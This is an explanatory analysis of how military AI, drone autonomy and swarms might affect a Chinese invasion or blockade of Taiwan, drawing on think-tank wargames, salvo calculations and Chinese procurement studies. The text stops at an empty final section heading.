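# Does military AI shift the balance in the Taiwan Strait toward China or the United States?

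## How AI could help each side in a war over Taiwan

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy off China's south-eastern coast. The Chinese Communist Party has regarded the island as part of the People's Republic since 1949 and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has long declined to say whether it would fight for the island. All three are putting artificial intelligence into drones (uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines), surveillance or military command. What each could gain from AI depends on what an attacker would have to do to invade Taiwan and where the invasion could fail.

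### The invasion task

To invade Taiwan, China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), would have to carry an army about 170 km across the Taiwan Strait and keep it supplied under fire. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the three phases of such an invasion in wargames.

In the first phase of an invasion, the PLA would blind Taiwan's satellites, cut its digital networks and jam navigation signals, then bombard aircraft, ships, launchers, radars and headquarters with thousands of air and missile strikes. In the second phase, large amphibious ships would cross the strait, stop beyond the range of many coastal weapons and send troops ashore in landing craft and helicopters, while paratroopers seized airfields and attacked the coastal defenders from behind. The ships would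 have to make the crossing many times to build a lodgment, a beachhead secure enough to take in reinforcements and supplies. In the last phase, the troops would break out towards Taipei through mountain passes, over rivers and into dense cities.

The second phase is limited by how many troops China's ships can carry. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite one estimate that the Chinese navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip. The Allies landed 156,115 in Normandy on the first day, about eight times as many. China plans to add civilian vessels, but these would be easy targets until the PLA held a foothold ashore. A landing ship put out of action on the first crossing is also unavailable for every later one. The defenders don't have to sink it, because a "mission kill", damage that stops a ship from doing its task, is enough if repairs take days.

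China's forces are growing quickly. Adm. Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, said on 5 December 2026 that China had added more than 30 naval combatants, 200 modern fighters and over 800 ballistic missiles in 18 months. He also said its satellites had increased from 274 in 2021 to over 1,200 (Altman 2026, *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*). The missiles allow a heavier bombardment, and the satellites make targets easier to find. The ship figure does not separate landing ships from destroyers, so it doesn't directly measure how many troops China could now carry.

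None of that growth is in itself an effect of AI. AI shifts the balance only if it changes the odds that an invasion succeeds, or the losses it would cause, compared with the same war fought without AI.

Nobody knows whether the United States would intervene, so China's military balance with Taiwan alone matters as well as its balance with Taiwan and the United States together. A technology that helps American forces at long range would not help Taiwan if those forces stayed away. President Biden said repeatedly that the United States would intervene. President Trump has been less clear, and has demanded that Taiwan spend 10 per cent of its national income on defence. In its 2026 defence strategy, the Pentagon promises a strong defence of the island chain that includes Taiwan, but does not mention Taiwan by name.

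### Four uses of AI

One use of AI is to recognise targets in data from intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the work of finding and tracking enemy forces. Satellites, aircraft and drones collect far more data than analysts can review, and software that picks out a ship or a launcher shortens the time between seeing it and shooting at it. The War Zone's *Blind, See, Kill* reports that Adm. John Aquilino, Paparo's predecessor, set a goal of locating 1,000 targets in 24 hours, each precisely enough to fire at.

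The defenders would look for troop transports among warships, decoys and militia boats, some carrying reflectors and false heat sources. The PLA would look for small launchers in cities and forests, where a pickup truck loaded with drones looks like any other. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that China could fly at least 100 fighter sorties every two hours to find them. Better target recognition would probably help China more here, because a truck is much harder to find than a fleet at sea and because China would have begun by striking Taiwan's sensors.

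AI could also help weapons keep working when they are jammed. The PLA would attack both the radio links that remotely piloted drones depend on and the satellite navigation that most long-range weapons use. Autonomy is a weapon's ability to navigate, recognise targets or attack without a live link to an operator. Its simplest useful form is terminal guidance, which steers the weapon in the last stretch before impact. Ukrainian companies sell a version called pixel lock, in which the operator selects a target on the screen and the drone keeps flying towards it even if the link fails. Aviation Week's *Invade Taiwan?* describes a more ambitious effort, begun in September 2023 by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to develop an adapter and software that would let commercial drones continue parts of a mission after losing contact. Both sides can use such software, but it most helps the side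 facing heavier jamming, which during the crossing would be Taiwan.

AI could also coordinate drones in a swarm, so that they divide up the targets and time their arrival from several directions. Drones flown separately may crowd onto one ship and leave the next untouched. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), a survey of Chinese military writing for the US research organisation CNA, quotes Senior Colonel Wu Minwen, a PLA professor, who attributes the superiority of swarms to their scale, their mix of drone types and their "algorithmization", meaning that software takes over information processing. Only algorithmization requires AI, and Wu also sees a danger in it because an enemy might decipher the algorithms.

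Chinese authors often cite a US Naval Postgraduate School simulation in which eight drones attacked a destroyer with the Aegis air-defence system and an average of 2.8 got through. This is good evidence that attacking in numbers can overwhelm a ship's defences, but it doesn't show how much coordination among the drones adds.

Finally, software could help commanders decide. Aquilino described a tool named Stormbreaker that runs through scenarios and compares plans faster than staff officers can by hand, and a Joint Fires Network that would give every unit the same targeting picture. The network had grown from eight nodes in one exercise to 20 in the next. Aquilino also acknowledged that he had 16 separate networks for working with partners and could not get two of them onto the same screen. Decision support matters most to a commander whose plan is failing. The Americans would need it to combine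 forces scattered across an ocean, and the PLA would need it to rearrange a tightly timed landing after the first losses.

### What cheap drones do without AI

Much of what people expect from AI in the Strait would come from cheap drones even without AI. A warship carries a limited number of interceptors, and a decoy with no AI can use one up. A drone can lay mines along a preset route. Pettyjohn and Campbell propose underwater drones that count passing ships and let the first ones go by, to improve the chance of hitting something valuable. Sea mines have long worked this way. Clark and Patt of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, argued in 2024 that existing uncrewed vehicles have enough automation to find slow transports in a confined area, with no need for new advances in AI.

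AI's remaining role for the defenders is narrow but hard to replace. It can keep cheap weapons useful after communication links and satellite signals are lost. Within about 5 km of the beach, an operator can instead steer a small drone through a wire, but at 80 km there is no substitute for AI. Under heavy jamming, long-range drones without their own navigation or seekers would be of little use against a moving fleet, however many Taiwan had bought.

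### The defenders' case

The best-known plan for using drones in the Strait is called "hellscape". Aquilino used the word in public at a defence industry conference on 28 August 2023, though Pettyjohn and Campbell credit Paparo with coining it in June 2024. Aviation Week quoted Aquilino's remark that autumn, and it also appears in Responsible Statecraft's *US military promises 'hellscape' of drone swarming in future China war* (2023). *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a Naval War College study of the PLA's mostly scornful public reaction, also dates the term to August 2023. That same month, the Pentagon announced Replicator, its programme to field thousands of expendable drones quickly.

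Paparo gave the fullest public account of the American version. As soon as the invasion fleet began to move, US forces would send thousands of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft into the Strait. He told the Washington Post that the aim was to make the PLA "utterly miserable for a month" and so buy time for everything else, the Taipei Times reported. Paparo believed that China wanted a short war, over before other countries could react, according to The Washington Times (2024). Delay would defeat that plan even if most of the fleet stayed afloat.

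Distance is the weak point. Unless American troops were already on Taiwan, they would have to launch their drones from far away, and long-range drones cost more, so there would be fewer of them. The month would also be much less useful if no American force were on its way.

Pettyjohn and Campbell adapted the idea so that Taiwan could carry it out alone. Taiwanese forces could not stop the opening bombardment, so they would hide to survive it and come out when the fleet sailed. Their attack would then build through four layers.

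| Distance from shore | Main weapons | Purpose | What the weapons must do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 40 km | Attack drones with a range of at least 300 km, drone boats, underwater drones, some cruise missiles | Break up the formation, use up interceptors, damage ships | Navigate under jamming, then find and hit a ship |
| 40 to 5 km | Mines laid and replaced by drones; attack drones in salvos of 15 to 20; anti-aircraft missiles that loiter | Slow and scatter the landing craft | Follow preset routes; search for aircraft with optical sensors |
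| Last 5 km | Small drones flown through an onboard camera, short-range missiles, guided rockets | Destroy landing craft on a run of about ten minutes | Hold a target after the link fails |
| The beach | Mines at the exits, small drones, antitank missiles, armed ground robots | Pin the troops down and hit ships as they unload | Hold a target after the link fails, unless a wire connects the drone |

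In the outer layer, Taiwan would need to know only the fleet's rough position, speed and heading. Each drone would carry its own sensor and attack any ship it met. Picking out the troop transports would require live tracking and long-range communications, and Pettyjohn and Campbell think Taiwan should not count on having either. Many drones would be wasted on decoys and militia boats, so the design requires tens of thousands of them, far more than Taiwan makes in a year. It also depends on mobile air defences to keep Chinese aircraft from circling over the launch teams, because otherwise the drones might never take off.

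The Hudson proposals use similar weapons but give them a smaller job. In *Use “Hedge Forces” to Break the Pentagon’s Force-Structure Death Spiral* (2024), Patt and Clark proposed an American force designed only for this scenario. They estimated that it would cost about as much as two planned destroyers or one planned attack submarine. Its short-range drones would act as a moving minefield in narrow zones along Taiwan's coast, damaging some transports and slowing the rest. The drones would also force the escorts to switch on their defences, which would make the escorts targets for US missiles fired from farther away.

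Clark writes in *One Size Doesn't Fit All* that a hellscape "cannot stop an invasion alone". American aircraft, submarines and ships would have to destroy the rest of the invasion fleet with missiles. Crewed surface ships would struggle to get close enough and survive, so Clark wants uncrewed vessels carrying 16 to 32 missiles each, based in advance at allied facilities near the Strait. Larger vessels would be easier to detect and valuable enough for the enemy to fire several salvos at them. Smaller ones would often need to coordinate their attacks to get through a target's defenses, and jamming could prevent that.

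The two think tanks roughly agree on how sophisticated the drones' AI must be but disagree on how much damage the drones can do. CNAS thinks drones could defeat the landing at the water's edge when combined with Taiwan's mines, missiles and rockets, while Hudson thinks they would prepare the way for American firepower. If Clark is right, AI in cheap drones can improve the odds of an American defence succeeding but still leave Taiwan unable to hold out alone.

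The American half of that defence also depends much more on communications, because ships and aircraft 500 miles or more from Taiwan would have to find, track and hit the fleet at short notice. Clark and Patt concede that the PLA, fighting close to home, has many ways to disrupt that process.

### China's case

Breaking such chains is central to how the PLA thinks about war. In a 2018 study for the RAND Corporation, Jeffrey Engstrom reconstructed a theory called systems confrontation from Chinese military texts. In this theory, war is a contest between whole networks of sensors, command posts and weapons, and a side can win by paralysing the other's network without destroying every ship and gun. The first phase of an invasion follows this logic closely. PLA doctrine requires control of the air, the sea and information before a landing, and the opening strikes target satellites, data links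 and headquarters.

AI could make that attack more effective by identifying the important nodes sooner and noticing when the enemy has repaired or moved them. The Joint Fires Network would be an attractive target, even if it improves American targeting. The CNAS design is much less vulnerable, because a drone with its own sensor doesn't need the network once it is in the air, although its crew still needs the network to learn at least when the fleet is coming and roughly where.

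The PLA divides the history of war into eras by their dominant technology. Its analysts hold that mechanised war gave way to "informatized" war, which is now giving way to "intelligentized" war, in which AI is used throughout surveillance, command and weapons. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 called for intelligentized weapons. But Ditter found PLA experts still debating which systems and doctrine such a war requires, and writers from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences warned in 2024 that uncrewed equipment was not ready to replace most soldiers.

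The writings are more concrete about drones. A 2020 paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology describes their use at each stage of a landing. During the crossing, swarms would watch the enemy and the sea conditions and deliver supplies. At the beach, some would lure Taiwan's radars away from the main thrust, while others jammed air defences or struck hidden strongholds. Once troops were ashore, swarms would clear obstacles, find targets for long-range fire and lead the most dangerous attacks. A 2023 paper from the Dalian Naval Academy adds early warning of low-flying missiles such as Taiwan's Hsiung Feng III. A ship's radar cannot detect these missiles beyond the horizon, so the fleet would send out drones to spot them.

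Chinese researchers are also working on how to defeat enemy swarms. One 2024 article describes a layered defence. Artillery would hit launch sites more than 200 km away. Between 200 and 50 km, jammers would attack the drones' links and missiles would target the drones themselves. Inside 50 km, microwaves, lasers and armed drones would take over, joined in the last 5 km by rapid-fire guns, smoke and false targets. Onboard autonomy lets drones keep operating when their links are jammed, but it is less help against smoke and false targets, which fool the sensors that autonomous drones rely on.

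The survey also includes a blockade. In June 2024 a team led by PLA engineer Chen Huijie published simulations in which drones alone sealed off an unnamed island shaped roughly like Taiwan. High-altitude aircraft watched from above 20 km, beyond the reach of most air-defence missiles, while smaller drones confirmed targets from lower altitudes and armed drones and radar-seeking missiles attacked. Once the force was large and varied enough, it controlled the island and the surrounding waters, and adding more or better drones did not necessarily help. Simulations by one side's own engineers are weak evidence about a real blockade, but the CNAS plan offers little for that kind of war. A second article, *Hellscape Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), says the CNAS concept fits only a large-scale invasion.

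It is uncertain how much of this the PLA can already do. A Chinese state company tested a launcher for 48 drones in or before 2020, and state television reported one for up to 200 in 2021. In July 2021, an amphibious brigade used a swarm of small drones to scout ahead of the troops in a landing exercise. State television called this the first such use but did not say how many drones took part. A Chinese magazine later reported that some of them jammed and others made suicide attacks. In April 2025, the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, judged that swarm tactics were closer to use than joint operations between drones and crewed forces. But it found no public evidence that any of the prototypes had reached full operational status in line units, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

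## What wargames and calculations show

No military has landed troops against a defender with large numbers of precision weapons, so forecasts of an invasion rest on wargames and simpler calculations. In a wargame built for analysis, players give orders to each side's forces, and a set of rules converts the orders into losses. For example, a player can send bombers against a group of destroyers, but the rules determine how many missiles get through.

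The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published an unusually well-documented wargame in *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023). The game simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 and was played 24 times. More than 2,500 counters represented aircraft squadrons, groups of ships, submarines and ground units. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most runs lasted about three weeks of simulated war. The designers based some rules on past battles and others on data about weapons. For example, they used the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to work out how fast China could land troops.

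### How orders become losses

In the rule for supersonic anti-ship missiles, for example, the designers assumed that 15 per cent fail at or soon after launch. The defending ships fire two interceptors at each remaining missile. Each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, so at least one hits 91 per cent of the time. Of the missiles that survive, 10 per cent miss because their guidance fails, and jamming and last-moment defences stop 70 per cent. The designers also gave each side a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic mistake.

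They then reduced all this to one roll of a 20-sided die for every salvo of 25 missiles. A roll of 1 to 6 means no hits, 7 to 13 means one, 14 to 17 means two and 18 or 19 means three. A 20 destroys the whole group of ships. In their example, Chinese bombers fire 96 missiles in four salvos at two American destroyers and a cruiser. The rolls are 13, 3, 15 and 2, which gives three hits. Each ship takes one hit and is put out of action.

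Under the standard rules of Cancian and colleagues' wargame, an average of 7.4 per cent of supersonic missiles and 5.6 per cent of slower ones hit their targets. Defenders have done much worse in real combat, where 34 of the 124 missiles fired since 1967 at warships that were alert and defending themselves hit, or 27 per cent. Cancian and colleagues therefore included an alternative rule in which 25 per cent hit. The higher hit rate hurts China more because it has far more ships exposed to attack.

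*Assassin's Mace*, another wargame widely used in American war colleges, assumes that when an American F-35 meets a Chinese J-20, each has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the other. The CSIS team thought this far too high, since even in the Battle of Britain losses were only about 2 per cent of aircraft per sortie. Official test data can be wrong too. The US Air Force projected a 92 per cent hit rate for the AIM-9J air-to-air missile before it went to Vietnam, but analysts later put the real figure at 13 per cent. Claims about how well a drone's software finds ships deserve the same caution until it has been used against a fleet that is jamming and shooting back.

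### The invasion game

Three runs used the assumptions that the designers thought most likely, including immediate American intervention and the use of American bases in Japan. China lost two of them decisively, and the third ended in a stalemate leaning against it. China lost at least 90 per cent of its amphibious fleet in all three. Another 18 runs used assumptions more favourable to China, such as late American mobilisation or weaker Taiwanese ground forces. China lost four of these decisively, and 14 ended in stalemate. Seven of the stalemates leaned against China, three leaned towards it and four could have gone either way.

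| Average per run | Most likely assumptions (3 runs) | Assumptions favouring China (18 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese troops ashore at the end | 30,000 | 43,000 |
| Share of Taiwan they held | 7% | 17% |
| US and Japanese combat aircraft lost | 382 | 645 |
| Chinese combat aircraft lost | 155 | 327 |
| US and Japanese ships lost | 43 | 28 |
| Chinese ships lost | 138 | 113 |

The United States lost two aircraft carriers in each of the first three runs. About 90 per cent of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost were destroyed on the ground by Chinese missiles.

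These averages are not forecasts. The designers identified 25 uncertain assumptions, which would allow about 33.5 million different games even if each assumption could take only two values. The results also depend on the players' choices. In one run, the Chinese player tried to defend the mainland coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the invasion fleet in a single turn. Later players avoided that mistake, and the designers treated the result as an outlier.

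CSIS also played a version in which Taiwan fights alone. The United States sends no combat forces, Japan stays neutral, and China's ships and missiles make resupply essentially impossible. Cancian and colleagues concluded from all the games that an invasion fails only if the United States joins within days and with its full capabilities. If they are right, the defenders' position is fairly good with American help and bad without it, so any advantage from AI or cheap drones has the most room to change the outcome when Taiwan fights alone.

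The game is of little use for measuring that advantage. Its rules allowed only capabilities that a country had demonstrated or had concrete plans to field. The main assumptions the designers varied were about politics, mobilisation, training, missile stocks, ship defences and air bases. None were about drones or AI, so comparing runs doesn't show what either would add.

The wargame's designers assumed that the JASSM-ER, a stealthy American cruise missile designed to hit targets on land, could also hit moving ships to some extent, using an infrared seeker that recognises targets. This ability would be a form of autonomy, though in a weapon far more expensive than a drone. It was unclear whether the missile really could hit moving ships, and this depended partly on software that the US Navy was planning to change. The designers expected the United States to have about 3,650 JASSM-ERs in 2026,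 but only about 450 of the related LRASM, which is built to attack ships. In the runs with the most likely assumptions, American players used up every LRASM within a week.

All 18 of the less favourable runs removed this ability. Three of them reportedly changed nothing else, and they ended in one decisive Chinese defeat and two stalemates leaning against China. With the ability, the results had been two defeats and one such stalemate. Cancian and colleagues call the missile's effect decisive, but a difference of one game in three could easily come from the players or the dice. The effect on how the Americans fought is clearer. Without the missile, they had to rely more on fighters with shorter-range weapons, and they lost more of these aircraft. Better seekers in existing missiles could save the United States time and aircraft.

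### The blockade games

China could also try to cut Taiwan off without landing troops. *Lights Out?* (Cancian and Heginbotham, 2025) reports on 26 further CSIS games about a blockade. It finds that China could cause serious hardship, particularly by targeting Taiwan's energy supply. But a blockade would also be dangerous for Beijing, because the pressure to escalate would be hard to contain and could lead to a large war.

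The hellscape plan is designed to counter an invasion and would help little against a blockade. Taiwan would need to get fuel ships into port and keep its power stations running. Long-range drones could watch the shipping lanes or threaten Chinese ships, but attacking those ships might start the larger war Taiwan would be trying to avoid. AI that makes an invasion harder could even make a blockade more attractive to China.

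### The swarm that decides the war

The boldest claim for AI in the Strait comes from simulations at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. In 2022, TWZ's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* reported on a talk in which David Ochmanek, a RAND researcher and former Pentagon official, described 1,000 drones over Taiwan and the Strait, flying at just under the speed of sound and looking like F-35 fighters on radar. The drones mainly find targets. Crewed aircraft stay behind them and fire without switching on their own radars, which would give away their position.

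Chinese air-defence crews must either use expensive missiles on the swarm's cheap drones or hold fire and let the drones find them for the aircraft behind to attack. RAND's *Can Cheap Drones Be the Answer to Tensions in the Taiwan Strait?* (2023) describes a similar dilemma in simulations by Clint Hinote, then a senior Air Force planner. China might have to ignore the smallest and cheapest drones, which could then keep watching its fleet and passing on targets.

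AI is essential to this design because nobody could pilot hundreds of drones by hand while China was attacking the satellites that carry the control signals. When one drone spots something that looks like a destroyer, others gather to view it from different angles. Software combines the views, identifies the ship and proposes it as a target. The swarm then assigns an incoming missile to the ship and can guide it to a particular part of the hull.

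The drones also have to stay in radio contact with each other. RAND compared eight classes of radio against various kinds of jamming and concluded that the links would hold if neighbouring drones were never more than 10 km apart. The drones would need to send only about a tenth of a megabyte per second, because each would process its own data first. Spaced 10 km apart in a square grid, 1,000 drones would cover about 100,000 square kilometres, nearly three times the area of Taiwan. At that density the swarm can survive many losses, because messages can take another route, but it fails where China shoots drones down faster than replacements arrive.

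In *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments*, Hamilton and Ochmanek (2020) give a preliminary evaluation of the drone network, which they call a "targeting mesh". They found that it could keep locating targets even if many individual observations failed, and that drones could usefully fly from as far as 1,000 nautical miles away. If each drone, including its launch, were cheap enough, the United States could keep replacing losses until the enemy ran out of interceptors. These findings are about whether the mesh would work, and they depend heavily on price. Drones that fly nearly as fast as an airliner and carry sensors and radios are much harder to make cheaply than the small drones now common on battlefields.

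The claim that such a swarm decides the war comes from wargames. In a 2020 Air Force game, a swarm was credited as a key contributor to China's defeat, although the victory was later reported to be "pyrrhic". The swarm acted mostly as a sensor network, but some of its drones were armed and could hit small ships. In another Air Force game, the officials judging the results were sceptical, and one asked who would control hundreds of drones. Ochmanek replied that software would, much as it directs 10,000 Uber drivers in Manhattan. But unlike Uber drivers, the drones would be jammed and shot at, and would have to tell troop transports from decoys.

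The swarm's success in these games is weak evidence that the AI would work, because the players were allowed to assume that it did. The games are better evidence of how much working AI would help, and they suggest it would help a lot if an American force were short of targeting information. The swarm would not protect American air bases from missile attacks, a problem to which Ochmanek acknowledged the United States had no answer. Most of the aircraft lost in the CSIS game were lost at those bases. Drones that find every Chinese ship are of limited use if the fighters meant to attack the ships have been destroyed on the ground.

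In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, RAND researchers Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) remain optimistic that large quantities of cheap, expendable drones could allow the United States to deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. This is only a possibility, though, and it again concerns American forces.

### A salvo of drones and missiles

The most useful public estimate for Taiwan alone is a short calculation by Pettyjohn and Campbell for the outer layer of their hellscape plan. In it, Taiwan fires 100 attack drones, similar to the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, and 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate four probabilities for each weapon and multiply them by the number fired.

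| | 100 drones | 50 Harpoons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the weapon works | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance that it gets through and hits | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the ship was not already hit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the hit disables or sinks the ship | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Ships damaged | 2.5 | 7.9 |

In total, the missiles and drones damage about ten ships, with the missiles accounting for three-quarters of them. One Harpoon missile does as much damage as six drones, mainly because it has a larger warhead and is more reliable. The drones also help the missiles by arriving first and drawing the defenders' fire, but the calculation does not estimate this effect separately.

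China has more than 140 major warships, so ten would be about 7 per cent of them. Taiwan is buying 400 Harpoons, enough for eight such salvos. If every launcher survived and the odds stayed the same, eight salvos would damage about 83 ships, though many of those might be escorts, militia boats or decoys instead of troop transports. Taiwan's own Hsiung Feng missiles would add to the total. For comparison, in the CSIS runs with the most likely assumptions, China lost an average of 86 amphibious ships and 52 other warships to American bombers and submarines as well as Taiwan's missiles.

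The warship count also understates how many ships Taiwan must stop. An invasion fleet would include transports and requisitioned civilian ships, which are easier to hit than a destroyer. Later salvos might hit more ships than the first because the escorts would be running out of interceptors, or fewer if Chinese aircraft had found the launchers. Most of the ships hit would be damaged rather than sunk, so some could return for a later crossing.

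Small changes in the four probabilities have large effects because the probabilities are multiplied together. Raising each by a fifth doubles the number of ships damaged, and lowering each by a fifth cuts it by more than half. The most doubtful figure is the chance of getting through. Pettyjohn and Campbell assume that 45 per cent of the Harpoons fired hit a ship. Under the standard CSIS rules, only 5.6 per cent of subsonic missiles like the Harpoon would do so, and the 50 Harpoons would damage one ship instead of eight. Under an alternative CSIS rule of 25 per cent, they would damage about four. The comparison is a little unfair to CNAS, since its missiles arrive among a crowd of drones and some of their targets would have weak defences. Still, the CNAS estimate is eight times the standard CSIS one for the same weapon, a larger difference than most of the effects that people hope for from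 AI.

AI could change several of the four probabilities. If the drones coordinated perfectly and never hit the same ship twice, the third probability would rise from 0.5 to 1 and they would damage five ships instead of 2.5. Swarming could add no more than that through better sharing of targets, although it might also help more drones get through. Software that aimed for a ship's radar or bridge could raise the chance that a small warhead disables the ship. Guidance that works under jamming would probably have the largest effect, because without it the second probability would fall towards zero.

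AI may not be the most important part of a long-range drone built to attack ships. Most Ukrainian drones that steer themselves use cameras and software trained to recognise objects, and Pettyjohn and Campbell think that approach is unlikely to work at sea. They want each long-range drone to carry a small radar that locks on to any ship, like the seekers anti-ship missiles have used for decades. The radar would make the drone more expensive, and reflectors on decoy boats could fool it, but it would need less sophisticated software than a camera.

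Buying more drones could matter more than either improvement. At the CNAS odds, about 415 drones without missiles would do the same damage as the mixed salvo, and 10,000 would damage 250 ships. The real number would be lower, because undamaged ships become harder to find as their number falls, and because Taiwan would have to launch the drones under air attack.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies reports playing the same war many times and changing only the software, which would be the cleanest way to measure AI's effect. CSIS did not vary drones or AI, TWZ reports no result for Ochmanek's battle without the swarm, and CNAS calculated a single salvo.

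The design of the CSIS game would also hide some of AI's benefits. Players gave orders for three and a half days at a time and could not change them partway through, so software that could rewrite a plan in an hour would not help them. Shorter turns would show the benefit, but the designers needed long ones to fit several weeks of war into a day of play.

The two studies show even less about what China could gain from AI. The defenders use both the swarm and the salvo, and neither study models a PLA with equally good software for hunting launchers on Taiwan. In the CSIS game, the designers calculated the effect of Taiwan's coastal missiles automatically each turn and did not vary how well China could find the trucks that fire them. If AI allowed the PLA to destroy half of those trucks before the fleet sailed, the number of Harpoon salvos would fall from eight to four.

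## What each side has bought, built and fielded

The CNAS plan would need tens of thousands of attack drones on Taiwan before the invasion fleet sailed. RAND's swarm would need 1,000 fast drones, plus replacements. A government can announce such a purchase without ever funding it, and even funded orders can take years to arrive.

| | Planned | Funded | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI for command, surveillance and targeting, described in over 9,000 requests to industry in 2023 and 2024 | 2,857 published contract awards in the same two years | Unknown |
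| United States | Thousands of drones by August 2025, then 200,000 cheap ones by 2027 | About $1 billion for each plan | Hundreds by August 2025 |
| Taiwan | About 208,000 attack drones and 1,320 attack boats | About NT$240 billion ($7.5 billion) over six years, subject to yearly budgets | Industry makes 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year |

China's row is the hardest to interpret because it counts documents, and few outsiders know which of them led to a working system.

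### China's purchasing records

Most public evidence on what the PLA buys comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to select these from a larger collection, then read a large subset themselves.

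Several Chinese procurement requests would suit a landing on Taiwan. One is for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, almost twice the width of the Strait. Another is for software that automatically matches intelligence from several sources to a target's location. A third is for fast, reliable links between reconnaissance and supporting fire. Many others are for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites, which would matter most if the United States intervened.

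The PLA also wants software that advises commanders, partly to make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its own officers. A landing that had lost ships on the first crossing would test those officers severely, and it would also test the software, because China has no record of a modern opposed landing to train it on.

Most of the requests have small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of experiments and prototypes, and they found no requests for major weapons. The records leave out anything classified, and the study mostly excluded robots and autonomous vehicles. It therefore can't show how many Chinese drones can find a target under jamming, one of the most useful things to know about a war in the Strait.

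Contract awards are better evidence, because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one. State-owned companies and research institutes with long ties to the PLA still lead, despite Beijing's efforts to bring in commercial firms. But an award doesn't show that the product worked or that a unit received it.

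An older CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning*, found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records. Comparing that number with the newer study's 9,000 doesn't measure growth, because the older study counted equipment contracts and the newer one counted requests of many kinds. CSET researchers who compared 119 Chinese contracts with American ones warned that their records dated from the COVID-19 pandemic, when supply chains were disrupted, and might not be typical.

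Chinese military writers admit that China faces serious obstacles in military AI. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found worries about scarce and poor data, inadequate sensors and networks, too little testing, and systems that an enemy could hack or deceive. The Chinese writers might exaggerate these problems to win funding, but China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its shortage of combat data is probably real.

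More recent records suggest that the PLA is quick to try commercial language models. The *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published in November by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee, cites PLA requests for servers that could run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that the PLA also used such models in cyber training and explored using them to write software on isolated networks. The committees' Republican chairmen want to bar Chinese models from US federal contract work, so they have a reason to stress the military link.

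Larger models need powerful chips, and Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA is seeking American-designed ones. Some are reaching China illegally. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing advanced Nvidia chips. Customs officers stopped 56, but the other 74 reached Chinese buyers, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. The case doesn't show that the PLA got any of them. Export controls on such chips would slow intelligence analysis and command software more than terminal guidance, which can run on a small, cheap processor inside the drone.

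Some Chinese drones are in service. A WZ-7, a large surveillance drone, flew over the Taiwanese-held atoll of Pratas in January 2026, and Chinese drones have broadcast false identities in flight, as USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) records. Neither the flight nor the false broadcasts require much AI. In August 2026 the PLA's newspaper was still describing AI-enabled swarms as a future weapon, according to ISW.

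### What the US-China Commission heard

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which published that bulletin, advises Congress. At a hearing on 30 April 2026, witnesses described how China could use data collected in peacetime to prepare for war.

In *Taking a Bigger Byte*, Falco (2026), an aerospace engineer at Cornell University, explained how China could predict American operations from the routine signals that drones produce, such as position, movement and power use. High power use with a steady position suggests that a drone is watching a fixed site, while bursts of movement suggest a chase. Machine learning could combine such signals from thousands of drones to show when an American system was moving from testing to deployment. Falco gave no case of China predicting an American operation this way. If it could, the PLA might notice preparations for a hellscape before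 the drones were in place.

At the same hearing, Joseph Lin, who runs Twenty Technologies, made the broader claim that China was turning data into "wartime decision superiority" (Lin, 2026). The Commission was more cautious in August, saying that China's use of data as a national asset could give it an advantage in AI (reported in Chen, 2026, *US advisory body says China's data dominance gives it AI advantage*).

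China is building up its underwater drones and seabed sensors, but the United States still has significant advantages below the surface, according to opening remarks at a March hearing on undersea warfare (USCC, 2026). The seabed sensors could help China find the underwater drones in the outer layer of the CNAS plan.

The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has chapters on undersea competition, data, AI and Taiwan. It warns that China is developing the means to blockade or quarantine Taiwan without necessarily invading, according to a summary on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, *美國會報告揭中國正結合多重手段加大對台灣施壓* (張, 2026). The PLA is also still working to be ready to fight over the island by 2027. The previous year's chapter, USCC's *Taiwan* (2025), said that new amphibious assault ships and mobile piers had improved China's ability to blockade or invade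 with little warning. These ships and piers directly address the PLA's shortage of landing capacity, which software cannot do.

### China's drone factories

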